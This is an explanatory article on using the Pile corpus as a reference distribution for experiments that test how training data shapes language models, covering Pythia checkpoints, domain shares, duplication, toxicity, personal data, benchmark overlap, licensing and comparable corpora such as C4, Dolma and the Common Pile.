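# The Pile as a reference distribution for experiments on how training data shapes language models

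## What a reference distribution is and why data experiments need one

The Pile is an 825 GiB corpus of English text that the research group EleutherAI built for training large language models and released at the end of 2020. Its 22 sources, described in *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021), range from web pages and Wikipedia to court opinions, medical papers and program code. Researchers now also use it as a reference distribution, meaning a body of text with a particular mix of sources against which they define a change in data and measure its effect. A typical study adds, removes, edits or reweights text in the Pile, then looks for a difference in the model's behaviour or internal structure.

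### How a model learns from text

A language model processes text as tokens, short strings that may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a run of spaces. Gao and colleagues counted about 0.293 tokens per byte across the Pile using the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, so a token covers roughly three and a half characters of plain English.

Training repeats a single exercise, next-token prediction. The model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, its weights. Given a stretch of text x, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training program checks how much probability went to the token y that actually comes next. The penalty for that one prediction is −log p(y | x, w), where w stands for the weights. If the correct token had a probability of one half, the penalty is 0.69; if it had one in a hundred, 4.6. The loss is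 the average penalty over many predictions:

L(w) = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)

The weights start out random. The program takes a batch of text, computes the direction each weight should move to lower the loss on that batch (the gradient), moves the weights a little way, and goes on to the next batch. Each round is called a step. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses both to set the size of the next move. These averages are called the optimizer state.

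A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one training step. The weights are enough to run the model, but resuming training as if it had never stopped also requires the optimizer state. Without it, the first updates after the restart would differ from those of the original run.

Most current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers containing components called attention heads. At each position in the text, an attention head brings in information from earlier tokens, drawing more on some than on others. One head might mainly fetch the previous token, while another might find an earlier occurrence of the current word and fetch whatever followed it. A small transformer can have 16 heads in total, while the largest model discussed below has 36 layers with 40 heads each. The numbers that a model computes between input and prediction are called activations.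 They change with the input text, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training.

Interpretability researchers study what the parts of a language model compute. They try to find out which heads let a model continue a sequence it has seen before, what a given pattern of activations represents, and when in training these mechanisms appear. Researchers use data experiments to find out which property of the training text produced the mechanisms, or the behaviour that depends on them.

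### Why a claim about data is a comparison

A model might complete "The capital city of France is" with "Paris" perhaps because many training documents mention Paris and France together. But we can't tell from a count of those documents, however large, what the model would have done without them. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) discusses this example and takes its definition of a cause from the causal inference literature. A property of the data has a causal effect on a behaviour if the behaviour measurably changes when a researcher alters that property in a controlled way, and the size of the change reflects the strength of the relationship.

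Under this definition, the altered property can be one of several causes, and altering it can change the behaviour without eliminating it. If accuracy on a set of facts drops from 90% to 70% after the edit, the edited text had an effect, and something else accounts for the remaining accuracy.

"The data caused this" is shorthand for a comparison between two training runs. One uses text with a data intervention, a deliberate change made while everything else is held as fixed as possible. The other is the control run, which uses the unchanged text. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) explains why comparing two existing models with different training corpora, though less expensive, fails in the case of gender bias. Two corpora differ in many ways besides their pronouns, and earlier work suggests that even the order of the training data can affect the resulting bias. Biderman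 and colleagues therefore resumed training on the same text in the same order and changed only the pronouns.

Even that much control leaves some noise. Nadkarni and colleagues repeated the same portion of training from the same starting state, with the same batches in the same order, and got different results each time. They attributed this to irreducible variation from training across several GPUs. They therefore repeated both the control run and the altered run, and reported the mean and spread for each. A published model is the result of only one run, so when an effect is no larger than the variation among identical reruns, comparing one altered model with one published model provides very little evidence of the effect.

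Swapping a few tokens isolates one property of the text, but the change may be too small to affect the model. Removing whole documents is more likely to have an effect, but it also changes word frequencies and raises the share of everything that remains. The altered corpus then differs from the reference in more ways than the researcher meant to test, so careful researchers need to keep track of the proportions.

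### Three uses of the same corpus

A corpus can serve as the reference in three quite different ways.

The most direct way to test how training data shapes a model is to edit the data, train a second model on the edited version and compare it with one trained on the original. Researchers can compare the two on anything they like. Training from scratch takes a lot of compute, but researchers with the right checkpoints can avoid it. Nadkarni and colleagues restart from a saved checkpoint and retrain only on the altered stretch of data, which took 150 steps for their larger, 7-billion-parameter model.

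Researchers can also use a corpus as the reference point for a small mathematical change, without training a second model. They take an existing model and estimate how fast some quantity inside it would begin to change if the mix of text shifted slightly. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, call this rate of change a susceptibility and compute it for individual attention heads. The estimate concerns only the first small step away from the reference, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if, say, half the corpus became code.

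The last use of a reference distribution is as a sample of ordinary text for measuring a model's activations. An activation of 3.2 cannot be interpreted without knowing which values are usual for that part of the model, so researchers run the model on a large sample, record the values, and check how often a given part responds and to which passages. This method does not vary the training data, so it cannot by itself establish what any of the text caused. The results also depend heavily on the choice of sample. Court opinions make up 6.12% of the Pile by bytes, so a unit that responds to legal citations would activate fairly often there and very rarely in a collection of film subtitles.

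A conclusion from one of these uses does not automatically apply to another. For example, finding that a head is active mostly on program code does not show that the head would be missing from a model trained without code. Testing that requires retraining the model on text that contains no code.

### The mixture formula

The usual way to write a shift in proportions is as a mixture. Let q be the reference distribution, q' the text toward which it shifts (the probe distribution), and h a number between 0 and 1. Then

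q_h = (1 − h)q + hq'

Each piece of text in q_h comes from the probe distribution with probability h and from the reference distribution otherwise. At h = 0, q_h is the reference distribution, and at h = 1 it is the probe distribution.

Take the Pile as q, GitHub code as q', and h = 0.1. By the count of Gao and colleagues, GitHub supplies 7.59% of the Pile's bytes. Nine tenths of the new mixture comes from the Pile and brings its usual proportion of code along; the remaining tenth is all code. GitHub's new share is therefore

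0.9 × 7.59% + 0.1 × 100% = 16.83%

The share of every source other than GitHub falls by a tenth. Wikipedia goes from 1.53% to 1.38%, and Pile-CC, the Pile's selection of web pages and its largest source, goes from 18.11% to 16.30%. These 21 sources keep their proportions to one another, so there is still about twelve times as much Pile-CC as Wikipedia.

A step that sounds like "ten percent more code" has thus more than doubled the share of code and reduced the share of everything else. If some measured quantity in the model changes, the added code and the lost prose are both possible causes. The effect also depends on the starting point. In a corpus that was already half GitHub, the same step would raise GitHub's share from 50% to 55%, a much smaller relative change. The question of what more code does to a model therefore has no definite answer unless we specify the reference distribution.

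Each share changes linearly with h, at a rate of q' − q. GitHub's share rises by 92.41 percentage points per unit of h, or 9.24 points for a step of 0.1. The loss of a model with fixed weights also changes linearly. If the loss is 3.0 on the reference and 2.0 on the probe text, it is 2.9 on the mixture at h = 0.1. A model trained on the mixture might not respond in proportion to h, so methods built on the formula are limited to small shifts.

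In practice, Baker and colleagues used h = 0.1, interleaving the two bodies of text so that every tenth item came from the probe set. Mixing the reference with itself in this way gives back the reference. Their reference was a subset of the Pile, and their models operate on tokens instead of bytes, so the 16.83% figure from the worked example does not apply to their experiment.

### What the experiments require, and how Pythia supplies it

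Retraining requires more from a corpus than the other two uses do. The text must be open so that researchers outside the original laboratory can edit it. The order of the training text must be known so that they can match each checkpoint to the stretch of text before it and replay the next stretch with one change. They also need checkpoints from the middle of training, with their optimizer states, and a full record of the settings. Estimating a small shift requires only a model's weights and samples of the reference and probe text, and reading activations requires only the weights and a suitable sample.

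Few models met the heavier requirements in 2023. Biderman and colleagues surveyed the well-known families and counted the checkpoints of the least documented model in each. They found one for GPT-2, two for Meta's OPT, eight for BLOOM and 30 for EleutherAI's own GPT-Neo. They built Pythia to fill the gap. It includes transformers of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size twice, once on the Pile as released and once on the deduplicated Pile, which leaves out near-identical documents. On each dataset, all eight sizes saw the same text in the same order.

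Each model trains for 143,000 steps, with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step. That is about 2.1 million tokens per step and 300 billion in total, or just under one pass through the Pile and about one and a half passes through the deduplicated version. Each model comes with 154 checkpoints: one before training starts, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and one at every thousandth step. The early checkpoints are close together because a model changes fast at the start.

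The models in the first copy were not trained on the last part of the Pile, so a count over the whole corpus is slightly wrong as a count of their training data. The exact reference for these models is the 300 billion tokens they were trained on, in training order. Biderman and colleagues urge anyone who studies the effect of the data to use the released tools that reconstruct each batch.

The design prioritizes consistency over performance. Even the smallest models use the large batch, four to eight times what was standard for models under a billion parameters, so that comparisons across the suite don't confuse the effects of model size and batch size. The first release was not fully consistent. According to EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* model card, three of the sizes had used batches twice as large as the rest, and the two largest models had followed a different schedule for shrinking their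 updates toward the end of training. EleutherAI retrained the whole suite. The benchmark scores came out the same, but the models could still differ in the internal structure that interpretability researchers look for.

Optimizer states for Pythia's earlier training steps took longer to become publicly available. A copy of Pythia's documentation stored in March 2025 by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, offers downloads only for the final step and asks researchers to contact the team for earlier ones. A later EleutherAI repository, *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints*, includes the optimizer states (Adam's running averages) for each saved step of the 1-billion-parameter model. Nadkarni and colleagues ran their retraining experiments on OLMo 2, a newer family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI that supplies everything those experiments require.

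EleutherAI has also trained nine more versions of each of five small Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, using different random seeds. The data order varies with the seed, and EleutherAI's *pythia 160m seed1* page points to files that record it. Including the originals, there are ten models of each size. Because these differ only by chance, they give a rough measure of how much two models can differ when trained on the same text.

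The two smallest Pythia models, with 14 and 31 million parameters, were added late at the request of interpretability researchers. According to a note on EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M* model card, the page hosted a model trained on the deduplicated Pile until 27 February 2026, where users would have expected one trained on the standard Pile. Anyone who downloaded Pythia-14M from that page before the correction and assumed it was trained on the standard Pile had the wrong reference distribution for their experiments.

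## What the Pile contains

The Pile has 22 named sources, called domains. Two are general web collections. Pile-CC is a filtered sample of the public web archive Common Crawl, and OpenWebText2 holds pages that Reddit users linked to and voted up. PubMed Central contains full biomedical papers, while PubMed Abstracts has only titles and abstracts. Books3 holds roughly 200,000 books, FreeLaw holds US court opinions, and USPTO Backgrounds holds the background sections of US patents. ArXiv is an archive of research papers, mostly in mathematics, physics and computer science, and Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites.

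The table shows the ten largest domains plus Wikipedia, using figures from Gao and colleagues. The last column is raw size divided by mean document size.

| Domain | Raw size (GiB) | Share of raw text | Share of the Pile | Passes per epoch | Mean document (KiB) | Documents before repetition (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC | 227.12 | 27.5% | 18.11% | 1.0 | 4.33 | 55.0 |
| PubMed Central | 90.27 | 10.9% | 14.40% | 2.0 | 30.55 | 3.1 |
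| Books3 | 100.96 | 12.2% | 12.07% | 1.5 | 538.36 | 0.2 |
| OpenWebText2 | 62.77 | 7.6% | 10.01% | 2.0 | 3.85 | 17.1 |
| ArXiv | 56.21 | 6.8% | 8.96% | 2.0 | 46.61 | 1.3 |
| GitHub | 95.16 | 11.5% | 7.59% | 1.0 | 5.25 | 19.0 |
| FreeLaw | 51.15 | 6.2% | 6.12% | 1.5 | 15.06 | 3.6 |
| Stack Exchange | 32.20 | 3.9% | 5.13% | 2.0 | 2.16 | 15.6 |
| USPTO Backgrounds | 22.90 | 2.8% | 3.65% | 2.0 | 4.08 | 5.9 |
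| PubMed Abstracts | 19.26 | 2.3% | 3.07% | 2.0 | 1.30 | 15.5 |
| Wikipedia | 6.38 | 0.8% | 1.53% | 3.0 | 1.11 | 6.0 |
| Other 11 domains | 60.80 | 7.4% | 9.36% | 1.5 to 2.5 | 1.78 to 545.48 | 4.1 |
| Whole Pile | 825.18 | 100% | 100% | | 5.91 | 146.4 |

The other eleven are older books (Project Gutenberg), self-published books (BookCorpus2), film and television subtitles, YouTube subtitles, DeepMind's mathematics problems, chat logs from the Ubuntu software community, European Parliament proceedings, Hacker News discussions, philosophy papers, US health research grant abstracts, and emails from the energy company Enron.

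### Why some text appears more than once

The Pile includes some domains up to three times in each epoch, or full pass through the finished corpus. This repetition expands 825 GiB of raw text to about 1,254 GiB. A domain's share of the Pile is its raw size times the number of times it appears, divided by that larger total. ArXiv has 56.21 GiB of raw text and appears twice, so it takes up 112.42 GiB, or 8.96%. Pile-CC and GitHub appear only once, so their shares are about a third smaller than their shares of the raw text.

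Gao and colleagues set the number of passes over each domain mainly by its origin and size. They gave academic writing the most weight because they considered it the best text, and they increased the weight of small domains so that these would noticeably affect a model. They allowed at most three passes over any domain and aimed for no more than two, a number that only Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg exceed.

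The components' raw sizes also partly reflect choices by Gao and colleagues. They collected 630.64 GiB of GitHub code and kept a random 95 GiB to limit the size of the Pile. For Pile-CC, they divided the Common Crawl archives of 2013 to 2020 into 3,679 chunks and processed 22 of them. The Pile's proportions are therefore a poor measure of how much code or prose there is online.

Repetition also makes editing harder. A researcher who wants to change a Wikipedia article in the Pile has to find about three copies of it, and missing one would leave the original wording in the corpus.

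### Bytes, tokens and documents

The shares in the table are measured in bytes. Token shares are different because the GPT-2 tokenizer produces 0.23 tokens per byte of Pile-CC, 0.44 per byte of GitHub and 0.81 per byte of DeepMind's mathematics problems. In GPT-2 tokens, GitHub's share rises from 7.6% to about 11%, that of the mathematics problems rises from 1.2% to more than 3%, and PubMed Central overtakes Pile-CC as the largest domain. Pythia uses a different tokenizer, trained on the Pile, so its token shares differ again.

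Counting documents instead of bytes changes each component's share much more. Books3 has about five times as much raw text as PubMed Abstracts but only 200,000 documents, against 15.5 million. After repetition, a random byte of the Pile comes from Books3 12% of the time and from PubMed Abstracts 3% of the time. A random document comes from Books3 about 0.13% of the time and from PubMed Abstracts about 14% of the time.

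A random sample of 10,000 documents from the Pile should include around 1,400 medical abstracts and 13 books from Books3. Those books supply about 12% of the text if the researcher keeps every document whole. Keeping only the first thousand tokens of each document saves computation, but it cuts the Books3 share to well under 1%, so the sample no longer has the Pile's domain shares.

Each source in the Pile fills Pythia's 2,048-token training sequences in proportion to its share of tokens. By GPT-2 token counts, an average Books3 book fills about 67 sequences, while seven average PubMed abstracts fit into one.

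### How selection and formatting shaped the text

The Pile's two web domains, OpenWebText2 and Pile-CC, lean toward the kind of page that Reddit users shared. For OpenWebText2, Gao and colleagues kept pages whose Reddit links had a combined score of at least three. They then trained a classifier to tell OpenWebText2 from ordinary Common Crawl pages and used it to filter Pile-CC, keeping about 24% of the pages.

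The Pile's GitHub data includes only repositories with more than 100 stars (a kind of user bookmark). It excludes files over 100 kB, most of which were repetitive machine output. The Stack Exchange data includes up to three answers per question, each with at least three upvotes.

Some parts of the Pile have distinctive formatting. In the Stack Exchange text, "Q:" precedes every question and "A:" precedes every answer. The same file converter turned research papers from arXiv and PubMed Central into Markdown, a plain-text format with symbols for headings and links. YouTube subtitles appear in several languages side by side, one minute of video at a time. An attention head that seems to respond to questions, or to science, could be responding to this formatting.

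### Topics, languages and dates

Gao and colleagues compared the domains' subject matter using topic models, statistical models that group words which tend to occur in the same documents. They fitted a 16-topic model to each domain and checked how well the Pile-CC model predicted the words of the others. It did badly on GitHub, the philosophy papers and the European Parliament proceedings. Pile-CC's topics included politics, education, sport and entertainment, while programming, logic, physics and law were largely missing.

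A training experiment points the same way. Gao and colleagues trained three models of 1.3 billion parameters, each on about 40 GB of text: one on the Pile, one on raw Common Crawl and one on CC-100, a heavily filtered version of Common Crawl. They measured the loss in bits per byte, which allows comparison across tokenizers:

bits per byte = loss per token × (tokens ÷ bytes) ÷ ln 2

A loss of 3.0 nats per GPT-2 token equals 1.27 bits per byte at the Pile's 0.293 tokens per byte. On held-out GitHub code, the model trained on the Pile scored 0.56 bits per byte (lower is better), the raw Common Crawl model 0.93 and the CC-100 model 1.65. On Pile-CC they scored similarly, at 1.00, 1.03 and 1.09. The specialised domains evidently contain patterns that a model doesn't learn from this amount of web text.

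The Pile is mostly English. Gao and colleagues used an automatic language classifier and estimated the English share at 97.4%. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), an audit of ten training corpora, used a different classifier and labelled 96.12% of documents as English. Both classifiers make mistakes, so the difference between the two figures means little. Gao and colleagues restricted Pile-CC to pages that were mainly in English, but the parliamentary proceedings cover 21 European languages, and OpenWebText2, the YouTube subtitles and the philosophy papers include other languages.

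Dates are harder to establish because the released files label each document with its domain but, as Elazar and colleagues note, have no web address or collection date. Researchers have to rely on the date range of each domain. The Wikipedia text is a snapshot from 1 March 2020, the Reddit links end in April 2020 and the arXiv papers end in July 2020. The Hacker News discussions run from October 2006 to 20 September 2020, and the patents from 1976 to September 2020. The Project Gutenberg books date from before 1919. A researcher who adds documents about events of 2021 or later can be fairly confident that the original Pile contains no descriptions of them.

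### Duplicates and odd documents

Elazar and colleagues compared short fingerprints of every document in the Pile and found that 138.7 million of the 210.6 million documents, or 66%, had at least one exact copy. The Pile's builders included most of these copies on purpose. The duplicates fall into 64.6 million groups, which leaves about 136.5 million distinct documents, somewhat fewer than the 146.4 million in the table.

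Accidental repetition looks fairly mild by comparison. The most frequent document in the Pile, a tiny settings file that Apple's programming software produces, occurs 3,775 times. In OSCAR, a web corpus covered by the same audit, one prompt for visitors to register occurs about 1.8 million times.

The Pile also contains accidental near-copies. Gao and colleagues didn't have enough computer memory to compare all documents across the Pile, so they removed near-duplicates only within OpenWebText2 and Pile-CC, where they expected the most. They found duplicate rates of 28% and 26%, respectively. An article from a news site that also appears in another of the Pile's domains would have remained in both.

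Exact-match counts also miss text generated from a template. Elazar and colleagues found many files for the Unity game engine that differ only in an identifier and a time stamp, and many documents from medical journals that consist of a single image link. Nearly 1% of all documents are exactly 8,194 characters long because they come from DeepMind's mathematics problems, which Gao and colleagues cut into 8 KiB pieces. Another 7,533 documents contain only spaces and line breaks. One encyclopedia in Books3 has 28 million words and symbols, compared with 361 in the median document.

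The most common run of ten tokens in the Pile is a row of ten dashes, so a researcher looking for the text that most strongly activates some part of a model may well find a divider line.

### Offensive text and associations with groups

Gao and colleagues rejected the US Congressional Record after finding a large amount of extremely racist text in it, and they dropped a collection of erotic stories that contained a lot of racial stereotyping. They preferred to document problems in the text they kept rather than remove them. Their profanity checker flagged a smaller percentage of words in the Pile as a whole than in Pile-CC. They ran it only on English sentences, partly because it treats the German article "die" as profane.

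Elazar and colleagues looked for toxic language with two other methods. A classifier found it in 8.27% of the Pile's documents, and a word list found it in 7.67%. The classifier flagged 16.47% of documents in OpenWebText and 5.75% in C4, whose builders had filtered out pages with certain words. It checked each sentence separately and marked a whole document as toxic if it flagged even one, so the percentage partly depends on document length. A novel with thousands of sentences is far more likely to be marked than a short abstract.

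Some words in the Pile also appear more often near mentions of particular groups of people. Gao and colleagues compared how often adjectives and adverbs shared a sentence with "he" and with "she". "Military" and "criminal" were much more common with "he", and "little" and "married" with "she". "Radical" often appeared with "muslim". They also found that the words around most racial and religious terms were slightly negative on average.

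Elazar and colleagues found neutral or slightly positive sentiment for most of the terms they tested, where Gao and colleagues had found negative sentiment. The exception was phrases with "black", which scored lower in every corpus. Elazar and colleagues think the results probably differ because they scored whole sentences, while Gao and colleagues scored the words that most often appeared near each term. An average sentiment score whose sign depends on the method is a poor baseline for a data intervention, and counts of which words occur together are easier to reproduce.

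### Personal data

In *Datasheet for the Pile*, Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022) state that they had no reason to expect personal details in most domains but could not rule them out, since checking every text was impractical. Elazar and colleagues searched for three kinds of personal details that have a regular format and checked 100 matches of each by hand to estimate how many were real.

| Type | Matches | Real, in the hand check | Estimated real occurrences |
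|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 46.2 million | 43% | 19.9 million |
| Phone numbers | 58.5 million | 65% | 38.0 million |
| Internet (IP) addresses | 8.5 million | 48% | 4.1 million |

The method works worse on the Pile than on plain web text. In C4, 99 of the 100 email matches checked were real addresses. In the Pile, the false matches included citation tags from research papers and, for IP addresses, section numbers from a technical standard. Because only 100 examples were checked, the number of real email addresses in the Pile could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 25 million. This range counts occurrences rather than people, since repeated documents count more than once and many addresses belong to organisations. The search missed names, home addresses and medical details because they don't have a fixed format.

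### Overlap with benchmarks

A model can score well on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, by remembering questions that were in its training text. Some developers remove such overlaps before training. Gao and colleagues did not remove them from the Pile, because nobody could predict which benchmarks later researchers would use, and they asked those researchers to remove the overlaps themselves.

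Elazar and colleagues checked 82 test sets whose questions have at least two parts, such as a pair of sentences to compare. They counted a question as contaminated if all its parts appeared in one document. Most of the test sets showed little or no overlap with the Pile, but a few showed a lot:

- 45.5% of a test of writing email subject lines, which uses the same Enron emails that the Pile includes
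- 32.2% of a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to
- 18.6% of WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences

These figures are an upper limit on exact copies, since the parts of a question may occur far apart in a long document. The search did not include the answers, and it would miss a question worded slightly differently. Contamination matters less for comparing two models trained on nearly the same text than for judging one model's ability, because both models were trained on the same questions. But it matters a great deal when the data intervention removes documents that contain those questions.

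### Versions in use

Researchers who say they used the Pile may mean any of several bodies of text. Reported sizes of the original also vary. The 825 GiB figure counts each document once, while the 1,369 GB that Elazar and colleagues measured includes repeated copies. Gao and colleagues shuffled the documents but kept the text within each one in order, and they set aside validation and test sets of 0.1% each. They removed exact copies of the held-out text from the training data, but near-copies can remain.

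The token count is equally confusing. In the Pythia paper, Biderman and colleagues put the original Pile at 300 billion tokens in one place and 334 billion in another. The corpus has 334 billion tokens with Pythia's tokenizer, while 300 billion matches the length of the training run. The standard Pythia models' training therefore left out about 34 billion tokens, or a tenth of the corpus.

Biderman and colleagues made the deduplicated Pile by removing documents above a similarity threshold of 0.87, which left 207 billion tokens, or 62% of the original. Removing only the planned repetition would have left about 66% of the bytes, so deduplication seems to have removed mostly deliberate copies. The domain shares of this version are therefore probably closer to the table's raw shares, with more web text and code and less academic writing. Training a model on it for one and a half passes would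 include a Wikipedia article once or twice, instead of about three times.

The tools for reconstructing Pythia's batches work from yet another version, in which the text is already converted to tokens.

Many interpretability studies need far less text, so small samples of the Pile are popular. A random sample of 10,000 documents, a common size, should contain only about three Project Gutenberg books and one Ubuntu chat log, which is far too few to draw any conclusion about those domains.

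### What was withdrawn and what remains available

The text in Books3 came from Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site for pirated books. Gao and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that the copyright owners had not authorised the site to post the books, and argued that non-commercial use for training was fair use under US law. In July 2023 the Danish anti-piracy group Rights Alliance used copyright takedown notices to force Books3 offline. By 2024 the rest of the Pile was no longer on its official site. YouTube has said that collecting its subtitles breaks its terms of service, and the film and television subtitles have caused a similar dispute.

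Gao and colleagues listed five domains for which neither the terms of service nor the authors' consent covered the use: Books3, OpenWebText2, BookCorpus2, OpenSubtitles and the YouTube subtitles. An "uncopyrighted" copy of the Pile, shared on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, leaves out these five. The name is too strong, since web pages in Pile-CC can also be under copyright. Gao and colleagues did not have the records to tell which texts within a domain were protected.

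The five removed domains make up 25% of the Pile by bytes. Without them, GitHub's share rises from 7.6% to 10.1% and Pile-CC's from 18.1% to 24.1%. Nearly all modern books are gone, and Project Gutenberg is the only remaining domain made up of books. Anyone who uses this copy to study a Pythia model has a different reference distribution from the one the model was trained on.

As of late 2026, complete copies of the original Pile, including the contested books, still circulate on file-sharing services. EleutherAI's code for building the Pile lets researchers leave out chosen domains, but scraping GitHub or YouTube again would not reproduce the text collected in 2020. In 2025, EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, a separate corpus of openly licensed text.

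## How comparable corpora differ

General web pages make up about 28% of the Pile. In the corpora that researchers now use for similar experiments, the share ranges from 9% to 100%. The percentages below are by tokens, except the Pile's, which are by bytes.

| Corpus | Tokens (trillions) | Web pages | Largest other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.18 | 100% | none |
| The Pile | 0.33 | 28% | PubMed Central 14%, Books3 12% |
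| Dolma 1.6 | 3.1 | 81% | code 13%, Reddit posts 3% |
| OLMo 2 mix | 3.9 | 95% | code 2%, academic papers 1.5% |
| Dolma 3 mix (for Olmo 3) | 6 | 76% | scientific PDFs 14% |
| Common Pile, as mixed for training | 1.0 | 9% | academic papers 27%, Stack Exchange 13%, code 13% |

The token counts are only roughly comparable because they come from different tokenizers. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.48 trillion tokens in the web part of its corpus, which is 9,812 GB. *OLMo* (2024), the report on the first large models trained on that corpus, gives 2.18 trillion for the same data.

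### Corpora made mostly of web pages

C4 is the simplest of these corpora. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) describes how Google researchers reduced one Common Crawl snapshot, from April 2019, to about 750 GB of English text. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), the main filtering rules removed lines that had fewer than three words or didn't end in punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences, and any page containing a word from a list of obscene terms. The punctuation rule would remove most program code.

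C4 also has a version without the word-list filter. Training one model on each version, with the same amount of text, would nearly isolate that filter's effect.

Dolma, from the Allen Institute for AI, combines 25 Common Crawl snapshots with code, Reddit posts, academic papers, old books and Wikipedia. Soldaini and colleagues first removed non-English pages and common repeated paragraphs, which cut the web text from 175 TB to 28 TB. They then removed duplicates and applied hand-written quality rules, because they accepted earlier arguments against using a trained model to judge quality. They also used a classifier to find toxic language and deleted individual sentences, so some Dolma documents are missing sentences from the original pages. They left out Books3 because of the lawsuits around it. Project Gutenberg is the only source of books, at 0.2% of the tokens.

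The OLMo 2 mix keeps several of Dolma's smaller sources but takes its web text from DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered selection of Common Crawl pages. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that DCLM-Baseline makes up 3.71 trillion of the mix's 3.9 trillion tokens. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together account for about 0.1% of the tokens.

DCLM-Baseline consists of the 10% of pages that a small classifier scored highest, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for testing whether a given text was in a model's training data. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) explains that this classifier gives higher scores to text similar to a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The OLMo 2 mix therefore leans toward pages that read like a chatbot's answers, unlike the Pile's web text, which favors pages that Reddit users liked.

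The main new component of the Dolma 3 mix is 805 billion tokens of text from scientific PDFs. Its developers also made a version for experiments, with about 150 billion tokens and nearly the same shares of web pages and PDFs as the full mix. Training on this smaller version takes far less compute than training on the full mix, and uses about half as many tokens as a Pythia training run.

### Openly licensed text

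Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) limited *The Common Pile v0.1* to text in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Their 30 sources include academic papers, code, patents, court decisions, parliamentary debates, books published before 1929 and transcripts of openly licensed YouTube videos. Only a small part of the web qualifies. To find it, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for licence notices, checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand, and kept only those that license all their content openly.

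The name "Common Pile" covers three different distributions. The raw collection is 7.6 TB, of which 63% is code and 13% patents. Filtering reduces it to 1.8 TB, with 14% code and 36% patents. Kandpal and colleagues then trained a small model on each of the larger sources, gave more weight to the sources whose models did well, and assumed that the small sources were good. In the resulting training mixture, called the Comma dataset, patents fall to 4% and peS2o, a collection of academic papers, rises to 27%.

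Many sources appear six times in the Comma dataset, twice the Pile's maximum, while only a quarter of the patent text is included. Kandpal and colleagues replaced email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in most sources with placeholders. The Pile still contains millions of real addresses, so it is more useful for studying how models memorise personal data.

Open licences let experimenters publish an edited copy of the text. Dolma's licence covers the collection as a whole, but each document's author keeps their rights. Kandpal and colleagues can't guarantee that every text in their corpus is properly licensed, since people sometimes repost copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to give.

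### Training order, checkpoints and stages

Restarting from a checkpoint requires a published training run as well as an open corpus. Pythia provides such a run for the Pile, and OLMo 2 provides one for its own mix. Kandpal and colleagues released the Comma dataset's mixture and the checkpoints of two 7-billion-parameter models, one trained on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion.

The number of passes over the training data can vary within a family of models. The OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters were trained for about one pass over the mix, and the 32-billion-parameter model for about one and a half. Editing a document might therefore change one training example for the smaller models and two for the largest.

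Developers of newer models also change the mix of text during training. The Pile's builders repeated small sources so that they would have an effect, while *Olmo 3* (2025) argues that valuable but small sources may have little impact in the main stage and belong in a later one. The last stage of training for the Comma models uses about 38 billion tokens from selected sources. Open-access books rise from 1.8% to 16% of the text in this stage, and patents and court decisions are dropped. Each final Comma model is an average of ten checkpoints from this stage, so it doesn't correspond to any single point in training. For a model trained in stages, the reference distribution depends on which checkpoint the researcher starts from.

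### Domains by source, topic and format

Every document in the Pile is labeled with its source, so a researcher who wants more court opinions can take them from FreeLaw and be almost certain of what they are. Dolma and the OLMo 2 mix also have source labels, but a single web source supplies 81% and 95% of their tokens, respectively, so most of the text in each has the same label. To divide up those web pages, a researcher needs a way to sort billions of documents.

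Wettig and colleagues built a tool for this called WebOrganizer, which gives each web page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. The format is the kind of page, such as a news article or a product page. They trained two small classifiers, first on a million labels from a smaller language model and then on 80,000 pages labeled by Llama 3.1 405B. They applied the classifiers to 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text, which had been filtered by simple rules and deduplicated.

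The largest topics were entertainment (8.1%), politics (7.9%), finance and business (7.5%) and sports (7.3%). Science and technology made up 4.1%, and crime and law 3.1%. The most common formats were personal blogs (22.9%), product pages (11.5%) and news articles (9.0%). Academic writing made up only 2.7%, whereas the Pile gets more than a quarter of its text from research papers and abstracts.

A shift toward court opinions shows how the two kinds of label differ. Court opinions would probably fall under WebOrganizer's "Crime & Law" topic, but so would a news story about a burglary, while financial litigation belongs under "Finance & Business". None of WebOrganizer's formats fits court opinions. "Legal Notices" covers terms of service, privacy policies and similar texts, and transcripts of court hearings count as audio transcripts. A researcher who wanted only court opinions would have to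 train a new classifier.

Classifier errors matter more when the target is rare. Suppose a topic makes up 3% of pages, and a classifier finds 90% of them but also wrongly includes 0.5% of all other pages. The selection then contains 2.7% of the corpus correctly and about 0.5% by mistake, so about 15% of it is off-topic. If the topic makes up only 0.5% of pages, more than half of the selection is off-topic. The mistakes are also unlikely to be random. Pages wrongly labelled as law, for example, are probably about related subjects such as politics or insurance, and could have their own effect on the model.

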